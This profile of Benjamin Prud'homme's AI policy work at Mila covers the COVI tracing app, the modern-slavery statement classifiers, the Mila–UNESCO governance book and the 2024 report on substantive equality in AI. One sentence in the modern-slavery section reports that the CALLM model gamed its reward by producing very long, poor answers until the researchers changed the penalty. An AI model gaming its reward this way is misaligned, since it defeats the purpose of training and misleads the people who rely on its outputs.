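# Benjamin Prud'homme's work on AI governance and safety policy at Mila

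## Prud'homme's role and Mila's policy programmes

Benjamin Prud'homme is a Quebec lawyer who works on AI governance at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal. He is Vice-President, Policy, Safety and Global Affairs, according to Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme*. He joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and is a former adviser to Canada's foreign minister on human rights and multilateral relations. Before becoming vice-president, he was executive director of AI for Humanity, Mila's programme of socially oriented applied projects, governance work and inclusion initiatives. He belongs to expert networks of the OECD, the United Nations and UNESCO, and sits on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Quebec Observatory on Inequalities and Legal Aid in Montreal.

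According to the OECD's profile *Benjamin Prud'Homme*, his post covers AI governance and public policy, AI literacy, responsible AI and a portfolio of applied projects. The profile lists his main interest as AI governance, particularly multilateral forums, human rights and the inclusion of marginalised communities. His best-known work is collaborative. He co-edited a Mila–UNESCO book on AI governance, co-led a project on equality in AI, and contributed to the International AI Safety Report, so his own opinions are hard to separate from those of his co-authors and his employer.

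Prud'homme's employer, Mila, grew out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). Mila is a non-profit with strong support from the federal government, through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, and from the government of Quebec (Mila, *Canada's National AI Strategy*, 2026). Canada has two other national AI institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In late 2025 Mila had 197 faculty members, more than 1,200 student researchers and 176 partner organisations, according to its impact report, *Leading in a New Era*.

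Bengio was Mila's scientific director until March 2025, when he became its scientific adviser. The change was meant to give him more time for AI safety research and international governance, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025). In June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems that answer questions truthfully instead of acting on their own. Mila incubated LawZero and serves as its operating partner. Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's who had run Google's AI research lab in Montreal, took over as scientific director in September.

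### The COVI white paper

Five years earlier, Bengio and Prud'homme had co-authored *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020), which describes a smartphone app for tracing Covid-19 contacts in Canada. Prud'homme is one of 25 authors but is not among the corresponding authors listed for public health, privacy, machine learning and other subjects, so there is no basis for crediting him with any particular idea in the paper.

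Most tracing apps of the time sent a yes-or-no warning to people who had been near someone with a positive test, but COVI's designers wanted a graded estimate of risk. Each phone would log nearby phones over Bluetooth, and its owner would enter their age, sex, health conditions and symptoms. A machine learning model on the phone would combine this with risk levels received from other phones to estimate how likely the owner was to be infected, and how contagious, on each day of the past two weeks.

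Suppose Bob develops symptoms. His phone estimates that he was probably contagious three days ago, when he spent the afternoon with Alice, and sends her phone a new risk level for that day. Her phone recalculates her own risk and may advise her to limit contacts, before she feels ill or Bob is tested. She sees the advice but not the risk figure, which the team withheld because people react to such numbers in unpredictable and sometimes counterproductive ways.

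Messages like Bob's could reveal who had met whom. To prevent this, two phones that met would agree on secret codes and use them to derive the address of a digital mailbox and an encryption key. Bob's phone would leave an encrypted message in the mailbox for Alice's phone to collect. The mailbox server's operator could not read the message but might still notice that Bob wrote to a mailbox that Alice opened. So the message would first travel through a "mix-net", a chain of servers that each remove one layer of encryption and shuffle the message with other people's. One server run honestly is enough to break the link between sender and recipient, provided the others do not tamper with the traffic. The first version left out the dummy messages that would have guarded against tampering.

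The proposal included no central database of contacts, but users who opted in would send their symptoms, test status, health conditions and age range, under a pseudonym, to a central server to train the model. The proposal described this data as highly sensitive and relied mainly on legal protection for it. An independent non-profit would hold the data, delete each record within 90 days, and never sell it or allow its use for surveillance or enforcing quarantine. Governments would receive only aggregate figures.

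Bengio and colleagues conceded in the paper that any decentralised tracing app of this kind is vulnerable to an attack that reveals who has fallen ill, and that a strict defender of privacy could reasonably reject all such apps. A hotel with 1,000 rooms, for example, could use just ten phones to find out which guest had fallen ill. Staff would carry a different combination of phones past each door. Ten phones give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, enough for every room. If a warning later reached only phones 1, 3 and 5, the hotel would know the room and could look up the guest.

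COVI was never released to the public. Patriquin (2020), in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, cited an unnamed source who said Ottawa was uneasy about the amount of data involved and several provinces preferred a simpler Apple and Google system that collected only proximity data. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, replied that the choice was the government's to make. In July the team announced that it would not release the app, to avoid splitting users between rival apps, and that it planned to publish the code. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a separate organisation, praised the team's risk analysis but questioned its treatment of diversity and its assumptions about how people would use the app, and said questions remained about transparency, accountability and security.

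COVID Alert, the app that the federal government launched instead, did badly. By February 2022, people had downloaded it 6.89 million times but had activated only 57,704 of the keys that reported a positive test, fewer than one for every hundred downloads, according to the magazine Policy Options. COVI would have depended less on such keys, since symptoms alone could raise a user's risk level. But it would have needed mass adoption just as much, and it would have asked users for more personal information.

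### Programmes for policymakers

Much of Mila's policy work brings researchers and officials together. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* says that policymakers must regulate or use AI with little technical help of their own, amid competing claims and vested interests. In 2024 Mila and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, started AI Insights for Policymakers, through which officials can put questions to AI scientists. More than 20 public and civil society organisations had used it by late 2025, though this figure does not measure whether the advice changed any policy.

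Mila also publishes policy papers. One, written with the British research centre CETaS, draws on aviation safety agreements to propose a three-tier "traffic-light" scheme for deciding when Canada or the UK could accept the other's evaluation of an AI system.

The AI Policy Fellowship began in August 2025 with 13 fellows from universities, companies, government and civil society. Each spends six months on a project with Mila researchers. The first group's topics included gaps in the EU AI Act where several AI agents interact, political persuasion by AI, the use of AI in international courts, and the recovery of minerals from mine waste. By the end of 2025, the fellowship had produced its first policy note, on quantum technology and AI, and had planned more than 20 events.

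Its first conference took place in Montreal on 15 January 2026. Mila's programme lists Prud'homme as giving the opening and closing remarks and chairing the first panel, on how to connect research with policymaking. The panellists were Elissa Strome of CIFAR; Karim Bardeesy, parliamentary secretary to the industry minister; and Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN. Mila's account of the day quotes many speakers but not Prud'homme. Some of those quoted argued for an idea of expertise that extends beyond scientists and officials. Adio-Adet Dinika, a fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued that data workers in the Global South see the harms of AI first and that nobody listens to them. Lynnsey Chartrand, who manages Mila's Indigenous initiatives, said that including Indigenous cultural data means asking permission and accepting a refusal.

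Mila's inclusion work, Chartrand's field, includes the Indigenous Pathfinders in AI programme, listed in the institute's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* as *Éclaireurs autochtones en IA*. In June 2025, Mila held its first Indigenous AI Gathering, with more than 170 guests.

The AI Safety Studio, which Mila opened in 2025 alongside studios for climate and for AI for Humanity, builds tools. Its first project concerns people in psychological distress who turn to chatbots. This is a narrower and more immediate problem than the catastrophic risks often associated with "AI safety". The day before the conference, the studio and the fellowship held a public discussion of chatbots and young people's mental health. Mila also announced a hackathon with the telecoms company Bell and the helpline Kids Help Phone to protect children from harmful exchanges with chatbots.

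### AI against Modern Slavery

AI against Modern Slavery has the fullest published record of the applied projects. Prud'homme is connected to it through his responsibility for the portfolio and is not an author of its three main papers. The project starts from Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018, which requires companies with revenues above AU$100 million to publish a yearly statement on what they are doing about forced labour and similar abuses in their operations and supply chains. The law prescribes the content of the statements but provides no template, and regulators cannot read thousands of them closely.

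In *AIMS.au*, Bora, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) collected 5,731 of these statements, containing more than 800,000 sentences. They turned the Act's requirements into eleven questions, such as whether the board approved the statement, what risks the company describes, and what it did for victims. Hired annotators then marked the sentences that answered each question. A model receives one sentence, with up to 100 words of surrounding text, and decides whether it is relevant to each question. Corporate prose makes this difficult. For example, a sentence about investigating violations and dismissing offenders counts as remediation, but a declaration that workers' rights are important does not.

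The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged sentences that are truly relevant) and recall *R* (the share of relevant sentences that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect score is 1. Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.721 after training on the annotated sentences, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 0.600 with instructions alone. Without that training or the surrounding text, the same Llama model scored 0.156 because it flagged nearly everything. Scores ranged by question from 0.932 for board approval to 0.500 for how a company assesses the effectiveness of its measures. On risk mitigation, two annotators' sentence selections overlapped by only 53%, so some of the models' errors probably reflect vagueness in the statements and the law.

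*AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on Australian documents would work on 50 British and 50 Canadian statements, using nine questions common to the three countries' laws. Performance dropped only modestly. Results were weaker on another task, distinguishing measures already in place from promises and from admissions of inaction. The trained model tended to miss relevant sentences, while GPT-4o tended to flag too many. Both confused related topics, such as a company's structure and its operations.

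A yes or no alone is of limited use to an official who must defend a finding. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by the Rules*, therefore trained another 3-billion-parameter model, CALLM, to justify each answer by the legal rules. During training, a second model scored the justifications, and CALLM was rewarded for high scores, correct answers and proper formatting. In early runs, it learned to get rewards by writing extremely long, poor answers, until the team strengthened the penalty for diverging from the original model.

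| Model | Australia | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, trained (Bora and colleagues) | 0.738 | 0.719 | 0.686 |
| CALLM (Xu and colleagues) | 0.639 | 0.617 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 0.617 | 0.614 | 0.573 |

CALLM narrowly beats GPT-4o, a result Xu and colleagues stress, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have since overtaken it. The comparison with the earlier Llama classifier is more informative. That classifier gives no reasons and scores about a tenth of a point higher on the Australian statements. On these figures, adding explanations reduces accuracy. The loss may be acceptable, since five volunteers preferred CALLM's justifications to GPT-4o's in 74% of their judgements, though none was a compliance professional. Both teams want a human reviewer to make the final decision. None of these models can check whether a statement is true, so even a flawless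 one would show only that a company had written what the law requires.

### The Canadian setting

Canada has no general AI law. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill that would have imposed duties on those who build and run "high-impact" AI systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In June 2026 the government published "AI for All", *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which promises $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, and new privacy and online safety laws. Mila welcomed the strategy "enthusiastically", in statements from Pisano and Larochelle, not Prud'homme. It had reason to be pleased, since the strategy expands a research chairs programme that pays for many of Mila's scientists and singles out LawZero and one of Mila's Indigenous language projects. Critics saw few binding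 safeguards. Osman (2026), in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*, reported that most protections lacked detail or were still to come. Taylor Owen of McGill University, a member of the government's own AI task force, called the plan "an AI adoption strategy". Helen Hayes, one of Mila's first policy fellows, objected that teaching young people how AI works does nothing to establish whether its makers designed it responsibly.

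## The Mila–UNESCO book Missing Links in AI Governance

In 2021 Mila and UNESCO invited people around the world to propose chapters for a book on neglected questions in AI governance. *Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023) collects 18 of the submissions, by academics, campaigners, policymakers and people from industry. Prud'homme edited the book with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, Golnoosh Farnadi, a computer scientist who studies fairness in machine learning, and three others. The Quebec government paid part of the cost.

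The introduction gives no selection criteria. Each of the three lead editors co-wrote a chapter, and the researcher Kate Crawford's contribution comes from her earlier book *Atlas of AI*, so not all the authors were outsiders who answered a call.

Before publishing the book, Mila and UNESCO planned a one-hour round table for the 2022 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting. The proposal, IGF's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022), lists Prud'homme as the first of five organisers but not as a speaker. Régis, Farnadi and UNESCO's Prateek Sibal were to discuss how AI governance could include minorities, and how to connect technical and social approaches to their rights.

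The editors used "missing links" to mean what people do not yet know about AI. The French edition, *Angles morts de la gouvernance de l'IA* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023), uses a term that means "blind spots". This term fits better because the people affected already knew about many of the problems in the book.

The introduction loosely groups the book's chapters, which are not divided into formal parts. The first chapters cover overlooked communities and the ethics of using AI in a pandemic. The next cover lawmaking, democracy and sustainable development, followed by industry, education and feminist ethics. The last chapters are by well-known contributors, including Bengio, Crawford and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns for independent audits of AI systems.

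Prud'homme and colleagues say little that is controversial in their own voice. They want AI to respect human rights and the rule of law and to leave nobody behind, and they offer the book as a space for opposing views. A notice in the English edition attributes all opinions to the chapter authors and not necessarily to UNESCO or Mila. The French notice adds that the opinions are not necessarily the editors' either. Prud'homme therefore cannot be credited with the chapters' arguments, except those in the chapter he co-wrote.

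### The skew of attention

Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese computer scientist at Princeton and Google AI, argues that AI research pays too much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as intelligent as humans. One community tries to build AGI, while another studies the harm this effort does or might do. Dieng considers the second community's work necessary but thinks it also keeps AGI at the centre of the debate, while work on health and climate problems is short of money and talent. She blames commercial incentives, excited media coverage and funders. Her examples include Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 and the number of papers technology companies publish at the leading conferences.

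Most developers, in her account, follow a routine that she calls task modelling. They choose a task, often one that humans can do, such as recognising faces or writing text. They collect a mass of data, train a large model on it, and then score the results. Dieng traces harm to the first three steps:

- **The task.** Some tasks are too dangerous to automate. In 2020, police in Michigan held Robert Williams, a Black man, for 30 hours after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as a suspect.
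- **The data.** Developers often take it from the internet, where many African languages and cultures barely appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from almost 500 billion words and produced hostile text about Muslims.
- **The model.** Dieng puts the cost of training one prizewinning language model of 2018 at $103,000 to $350,000, and that of a Microsoft–Nvidia model of 2021 at $100 million. Few people outside large companies can pay such sums.

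These cases show real harm, but they do not show how large the skew is, because Dieng gives no figures for how money or researchers are divided between AGI and other work. One of her examples even counts against the skew, since DeepMind, which she lists among the leaders of the AGI effort, built AlphaFold, a system that made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins.

To remedy this, she wants free public computing, free datasets that represent more people, and grants for methods that need less computing and data. She also wants researchers to work with specialists in other fields and to make more use of probabilistic machine learning, which combines data with prior knowledge and shows how uncertain the answer is.

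Suppose a new treatment works for 8 of 10 patients. The plain estimate of its success rate is 80%. A probabilistic model could start from what doctors know about similar treatments, say that half of patients recover, and give this knowledge the weight of 20 earlier patients. The combined estimate is then

(10 + 8) / (20 + 10) = 60%,

with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Prior knowledge keeps the small sample from misleading the model, so the method suits fields where data is scarce. But someone has to choose the prior, and a bad choice will bias the result.

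Dieng's proposals address only part of the problem. Free computing and methods that need less data would let more people build AI, including in countries with few resources. But they would not change the commercial incentives that she blames for the skew, so grants might build up an alternative field while the companies carried on as before. Methods that need less data would not prevent harmful uses either, since police could use them for facial recognition too. For safety, Dieng asks for transparency, checks on fairness and privacy, and systems that people can control, but she does not say who would enforce any of this.

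### Prud'homme's own chapter

The chapter that Prud'homme wrote with Bengio, Cohen, Leal de Lima Alves and Oder argues that markets produce too little AI with high social but low commercial value, and that governments should pay for more of it.

The main example is antibiotics. Drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. A new antibiotic could save many lives but would earn little, because antibiotics sell cheaply and doctors would hold it in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. AI could speed up the search for new drugs, but companies would still have little reason to develop them. *Missing Links in AI Governance* likens this to the "tragedy of the commons", in which farmers ruin shared land by overgrazing it. The comparison is loose, since the farmers overuse something that exists while the drug companies fail to make something new, but the case for public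 money does not depend on it.

The seven recommendations cover training, research centres, start-ups and funding for each stage from the laboratory to the market. Governments could also require AI contractors to publish the datasets they create. For the most expensive research, the authors suggest international organisations that are independent enough to plan beyond the next election. This goes further than Dieng's proposals, but it relies on governments to choose worthwhile projects. The authors also admit that it is hard to win political support for long-term benefits. They agree with the turn to regulation but leave that subject to others. The text does not show which of these ideas came from Prud'homme.

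### Indigenous peoples and their data

Valmaine Toki and Andelka Phillips, legal scholars in New Zealand, argue that developers commonly use Indigenous peoples' data without properly recognising their rights. They doubt that "value alignment", or building human values into AI, is enough to fix this, because most programmers work within a Western scientific outlook and their systems reflect it. They instead use the right to self-determination in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to argue that developers should obtain free, prior and informed consent before using Indigenous data, and that communities should help control the systems that use it. Toki and Phillips also propose international technical standards with a certification scheme, like those for payment card security.

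Their case study is a proposed electricity network for Māori communities on Aotea (Great Barrier Island), about 100 km from Auckland. The island has no public grid, and households depend on solar panels, batteries and generators. AI would predict demand, stop large appliances from all running at once, and direct surplus solar power to shared batteries. The *marae*, or community meeting house, might serve as the hub. The system would operate only on the island, which should help protect privacy, since electricity readings can reveal when people sleep, what they watch on television and even their religion.

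The project would follow *tikanga*, Māori principles of right conduct that stress balance and mutual obligation. It would, for example, take account of how elders use energy. The plan is a concrete example of community control, but the chapter reports no results from it. Planning around elders' needs also means collecting more information about them, which conflicts with protecting their privacy. Toki and Phillips would switch some functions off by default and give the community full control of its data.

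Their position conflicts with the chapter Prud'homme co-wrote, which supports more open data provided that privacy is protected. A Māori community could object to releasing even anonymous data, because it claims collective control over the data as well as personal privacy.

### LGBTI people

Jed Horner, a specialist in technology safety, begins with a same-sex couple in the United States who paid Facebook to advertise their music. Facebook rejected the ad as sexually explicit, apparently because the picture showed their foreheads touching. The couple tested the system and reported that it treated heterosexual couples differently. One couple's report cannot show how common such decisions are or what causes them.

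Horner's first remedy, the "social audit", would help supply that evidence. Before anyone assessed a particular product, companies, governments or civil society groups would study the disadvantages that LGBTI people face and the laws that contribute to them. The model is Britain's Race Disparity Audit, which publishes data on differences between ethnic groups. Horner also wants LGBTI people to help write international technical standards, and wants governments to review their laws. For example, if a religious exemption lets an employer reject gay applicants, the employer may also be allowed to use hiring software that rejects them.

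Social audits are the most useful and the riskiest of these ideas. They need data about sexual orientation and gender identity, which can endanger people if it leaks. In their chapter, Prud'homme and his co-authors cite a tool built to detect whether someone is gay, and warn that others could use such information to ostracise or abuse people. Horner points to an international privacy standard, but it offers little protection against a hostile government.

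### Including all countries

Marie-Therese Png questions whether including the Global South in AI governance benefits the people who bear most of the risks. It may not, because of what Png calls a "paradox of participation": an institution can include more people while the harm continues and the same groups stay in charge. Png asks for more than the inclusion of "all countries", which is how AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023) summarised the theme. Png also counts exploited people inside rich countries as part of the "Global South", and wants to redistribute money, decision-making power and control of the agenda.

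Png draws evidence from a survey of other people's research. Workers who label data for AI, often in the Global South, may have little protection if an employer withholds their pay. Patents held in rich countries make technology expensive to adapt. Models trained on North American data can fail elsewhere. Companies also test products where the law is weak. Cambridge Analytica, for example, used its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria before using them in Western democracies.

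Png recommends that governance bodies study debates in the South, agree formal roles with Southern participants, remove the barriers that keep them out of real decisions, and examine how earlier technologies excluded them. This remedy matches the diagnosis better than Dieng's. Its weakness is political, because the governments, companies and standards bodies that Png addresses would have to give up some of their power.

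### Prud'homme's launch statement and the book's limits

Mila launched the book in Montreal on 20 March 2023 (Mila, 2023). In the press release, Prud'homme, then head of AI for Humanity, described its voices as "sometimes optimistic, sometimes discordant, but always relevant". He said the book highlighted "the need for regulatory frameworks" to guide AI, take advantage of its opportunities and reduce its risks.

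The statement is in his own words but commits him to very little. He favours some regulation and thinks the contributors are worth reading. He does not name a law, a regulator or a penalty, or take sides where the chapters disagree. The statement is consistent with wanting either light rules for companies or a ban on facial recognition.

Neither the 18 chapter titles nor the editors' introduction mentions catastrophic risk from AI or loss of human control over it. The chapter closest to these topics, by Branka Marijan and Wanda Muñoz, is about autonomous weapons and deepfakes. Toki and Phillips briefly mention a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly surpasses humans, but call it uncertain. Dieng attributes the fear that robots will kill everyone to sensational reporting. Prud'homme's chapter warns that a drug-resistant microbe could threaten the entire human species.

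The book is mainly about who builds AI, who suffers from its mistakes and who makes the rules, partly because of its timing. The editors asked for contributions in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Dieng's main example of a powerful language model is GPT-3, and many of the harms in the chapters come from facial recognition, predictive policing and social media.

Catastrophic risk came up at the launch, in a public conversation between Bengio and Crawford. *For a socially beneficial and responsible development of AI*, a listener's notes on the conversation, reports that Bengio said AI might one day be as destructive as nuclear bombs and called for an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Crawford spoke about lithium mines, data workers and the environmental cost of computing. That same month, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause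 in training the most powerful AI systems. Neither his remarks nor his signature necessarily reflects Prud'homme's view.

### Reception and later progress

Early coverage of the book, such as AIhub's article and Larue-Langlois's *The urgent need for better governance of artificial intelligence* in the trade publication IT World Canada, mostly repeated Mila's announcement. IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed research centre in Slovenia, used its 2023 piece *Missing Links in AI Governance* to promote its own chapter on using AI to track progress towards the UN's development goals. None of these pieces reviews the book or reports an effect on policy, so they don't show whether it was influential.

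The clearest institutional change among the four gaps has been in global inclusion. According to Mila, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, co-chaired the first report of the UN Scientific Panel, published on 1 July 2026. But the panel makes no policy recommendations, so it does little to redistribute power in the way Png wants.

Progress for Indigenous peoples has been more modest. Mila held an Indigenous AI Gathering in 2025, and Canada's 2026 strategy includes Mila's language project. Both encourage participation, but neither gives communities the control over data that Toki and Phillips seek.

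Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer a person's sexual orientation. The ban addresses one danger to LGBTI people, but not the wrongly rejected advertisements or the lack of data that Horner describes.

The evidence on the skew of attention is mixed. Bengio now spends more of his time on AI safety, work that Dieng would probably still count as centred on AGI. Mila's modern slavery project, which uses small models and carefully labelled data, is closer to what she wanted. But its researchers started from Llama, which was made by Meta, one of the companies Dieng blames for the skew.

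## The 2024 report on substantive equality in AI

After the 2023 book, Prud'homme moved from collecting arguments about excluded groups to advising governments on what to do for them. He did this through the Global Partnership on AI. According to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), fourteen countries and the European Union founded this intergovernmental initiative in June 2020 to promote AI consistent with human rights and democratic values. The initiative partnered with the OECD in July 2024 and has more than 40 member countries.

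Prud'homme led the project with Paola Ricaurte Quijano, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico who is affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Mila supported it together with CEIMIA, a Montreal organisation that hosts one of the partnership's three expert centres (the others are in France and Japan, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*). At an event at Mila on 26 November 2024, they launched the report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, and a companion guide for policymakers.

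Twelve people proposed the project, including Prud'homme, Ricaurte and Catherine Régis, his co-editor on the 2023 book. The Indian organisation IT for Change helped to develop the research framework and specific recommendations, according to its *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*. Isadora Hellegren Létourneau of Mila prepared the guide, with contributions from both leads. According to a notice in the guide, the partnership's member governments and the OECD did not approve it, and it does not represent their positions.

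### Equal rules and equal chances

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Substantive equality concerns people's actual situations and opportunities, so applying the same rule to everyone may not achieve it.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on the records of its past staff, most of them men with unbroken careers. The model learns to reject anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. Of 100 men who apply, 10 have such a gap. Of 100 women, 40 do, mostly because they were looking after children. The model accepts 90 men and 60 women, so the women's success rate, as a share of the men's, is

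60% / 90% ≈ 0.67.

US regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The model still satisfies formal equality, because it is not given an applicant's sex and treats every gap alike, but it reproduces the exclusion in the old staff records.

The employer can drop the rule if career gaps do not predict poor work. When a gap does predict something, such as outdated technical knowledge, dropping the rule has a drawback, and retraining or childcare may be a better remedy. Changing the software cannot provide either, which is why the report's subtitle calls for "transformative" policy. At the launch, Ricaurte said the recommendations address "the root causes of inequality".

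One objection is that helping one group can disadvantage another. When groups' interests conflict, the guide advises officials to check that a decision is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. Courts use similar tests in human rights cases, but the tests don't settle how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

### The consultations

Derechos Digitales (a Latin American digital rights group), Research ICT Africa and Data-Pop Alliance ran the consultations. Some consultations covered a region and others a particular group, and some participants stayed anonymous. Civil society representatives from bodies such as Guatemala's national association of blind people and the health and social services commission of the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador helped to bring in marginalised communities. A separate group of six experts, including the Māori data specialist Maui Hudson and the refugee law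 researcher Petra Molnar, advised the team.

This kind of consultation reaches people through organisations rather than by random sampling. It is good at finding problems that designers miss. A blind person, for example, knows where a benefits website stops working. But it cannot show how common a problem is or whether a proposed remedy would solve it. People without ties to any organisation are also the least likely to take part, although they may be the most excluded.

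The project is usually described as having consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries, which is roughly four per country and too few to represent any of them. Mila and CEIMIA's launch press release, *New policy report presents key recommendations for gender equality and diversity* (2024), defines the figure more loosely, as people who joined "consultations or advisory processes", so the number who spoke for affected communities may be smaller.

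### Inclusive design and democratic innovation

The report makes fourteen key recommendations in four groups. Hellegren Létourneau's *Policy Guide for Implementing Transformative AI Policy Recommendations* matches them to policy instruments. The first group concerns who builds AI. Governments would introduce affirmative action for technical and non-technical jobs, train staff in public and private institutions, and fund designs that start from the needs of marginalised groups. They could also support certificates for design processes that meet diversity standards.

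The most contentious proposal in this group is to permit the processing of "special categories" of data, a term from European privacy law for sensitive details such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Legislators would have to change the law where it forbids this, and the hiring example shows why they might. An employer that does not know which applicants are women cannot calculate the ratio of 0.67, so a model can discriminate without anyone noticing. The same is true of ethnicity or disability, which employers often have no right to record.

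But collecting such data creates the same risk of leaks as Jed Horner's social audits in the 2023 book. Hellegren Létourneau proposes revising the law to provide "strong institutional safeguards" and protect the data sovereignty of Indigenous peoples and marginalised groups, but she does not specify the safeguards. The EU AI Act, which legislators adopted months before the report appeared, is more specific. It lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

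### Meaningful participation in governance

The second group of recommendations concerns who makes decisions about AI. Public authorities would hold citizens' assemblies, community juries and similar consultations, and would pay for participants' time and for interpreters, including guide interpreters for deaf-blind people. They would also fund training so that marginalised groups could take part effectively or lead. The guide uses a Māori data governance framework as its model for protecting collective rights over data.

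Legislators would have to give people a right to participate before a decision is made. The precedent is the 1998 Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice in environmental matters. If a government applied the same rights to AI, residents could demand a say before a city installed facial recognition cameras, and go to court if the city ignored the procedure.

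This is stronger than an invitation to a workshop, which officials can withdraw, but it doesn't give the public the power to decide. The convention requires authorities to take due account of what the public says, but not to follow it, so the city could listen carefully and still install the cameras. The recommendation on collective data rights goes further because it calls for marginalised groups to share in decisions that concern them. However, a community with real control over its data could withhold the data an auditor needs to test for bias.

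### Transparency and accountability

Under the third group, legislators would give people a right to detailed information about the algorithms and data behind decisions that affect them, and public and private organisations would have to comply. Hellegren Létourneau also lists audits for direct and indirect discrimination, and a standard for public bodies called "post facto adequation", which requires that a human be able to use the available data to explain any conclusion a machine-learning system reaches.

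If such a system flags a family for benefit fraud, an official would need to justify the suspicion from the family's file, rather than just point to a risk score. This is practical because nobody has to understand the inner workings of a complex model. But an official can usually find something suspicious in a file once a computer has flagged it, so the explanation might be plausible without being the reason for the flag.

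The report recommends that organisations complete a human rights impact assessment before deploying an AI system, with particular attention to the rights of marginalised groups. Legislators would make the assessments compulsory, and governments would publish guidance on how to do them and make the results public. Publishing the results matters as much as requiring the assessments, because a company may be lenient when it assesses its own product.

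Governments could act fastest on procurement. They already write their own software purchasing contracts and could include conditions on fundamental rights and due process. But those conditions would not apply when a private employer or landlord buys the same product.

### Access to justice

The last group of recommendations is for people whom AI has already harmed. A woman rejected by the hiring model would struggle to sue, because she cannot inspect the model or see how it treated other applicants. The report recommends easing the burden of proof for claimants like her. For example, she might only have to show that women were far less likely to succeed, and the employer would then have to prove that its rule was justified. Legislators would need to change the rules of evidence to allow this.

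She may also never learn that an algorithm rejected her. Another recommendation would therefore let equality bodies, such as human rights commissions, bring complaints without an identifiable victim. This is one of the report's best ideas, because the people with the least money and information would not have to start a case themselves. Commissions would, however, need enough money and technical staff to investigate.

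Legislators would also revise liability law to reflect the complexity of AI systems, in which the developer, the data supplier and the employer may each blame the others. The guide does not set out how to divide responsibility among them. It pairs this recommendation with regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of new systems under a regulator's supervision and can uncover problems early but do not compensate anyone.

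### The policy guide's steps

The guide divides the work into eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, which officials should revisit throughout a project. One such project might be a ministry's use of software to screen claims for disability benefits.

The ministry would first map everyone affected, including the disability federations and human rights groups that officials typically leave out (step 0). Before planning the system, it would invite some of them onto a committee with companies, academics and other interested parties, pay them for their time, and assess how much power they really have to influence or lead the decision (step 1). It would then set goals with budgets, deadlines and measures of success (step 2), and identify the rights at risk and the causes of exclusion (step 3).

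Next, it would give participants whatever they lacked, such as training, money or sign language interpreters, and would strengthen the bodies that oversee AI companies (step 4). Disabled people would help define the problem and design the solution, and would have easy-to-read documents and safe ways to report discrimination (step 5). The ministry would review the law, require a rights assessment, and make sure claimants could seek a remedy without fear of reprisal (step 6). Finally, it would audit the software, keep a public record of discriminatory results, and tell participants how it had used their advice (step 7).

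Steps 1, 4 and 7 address the complaint that consultation is often for show. Paid, well-informed participants are harder to ignore, and a ministry that must account for their advice will find it awkward to discard all of it. But the ministry still makes the final decision, since the committee has no vote on whether to proceed and no power to stop the project. The guide therefore only partly avoids what Marie-Therese Png, in the 2023 book, called the "paradox of participation".

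Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took a harder line on the riskiest uses of AI, saying that in areas such as law enforcement "the only option is to pause until sufficient safeguards are ...". The remark appears in Future of Good's *Robust regulatory frameworks needed to safeguard equity as AI systems proliferate*, a news article about the report.

### Prud'homme's essay

The day after the launch, the OECD's AI blog published *AI for everyone?*, a summary of the project's argument. It is listed among the publications on both Prud'homme's OECD profile and Ricaurte's, *Paola Ricaurte Quijano*, so it is a joint statement. It carries a notice that the opinions are solely the authors', which makes it better evidence of Prud'homme's views than the report is, but it doesn't show how his views differ from Ricaurte's.

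The co-leads argue that AI magnifies existing inequalities through its design and governance as well as its data. They think policymakers should start from communities and the technologies they need, because "adding" marginalised groups to discussions of AI is not enough. Access to AI does not give people a say over it, since poverty, poor infrastructure and a lack of training keep many out. People also need legal means to obtain redress when preventive rules fail.

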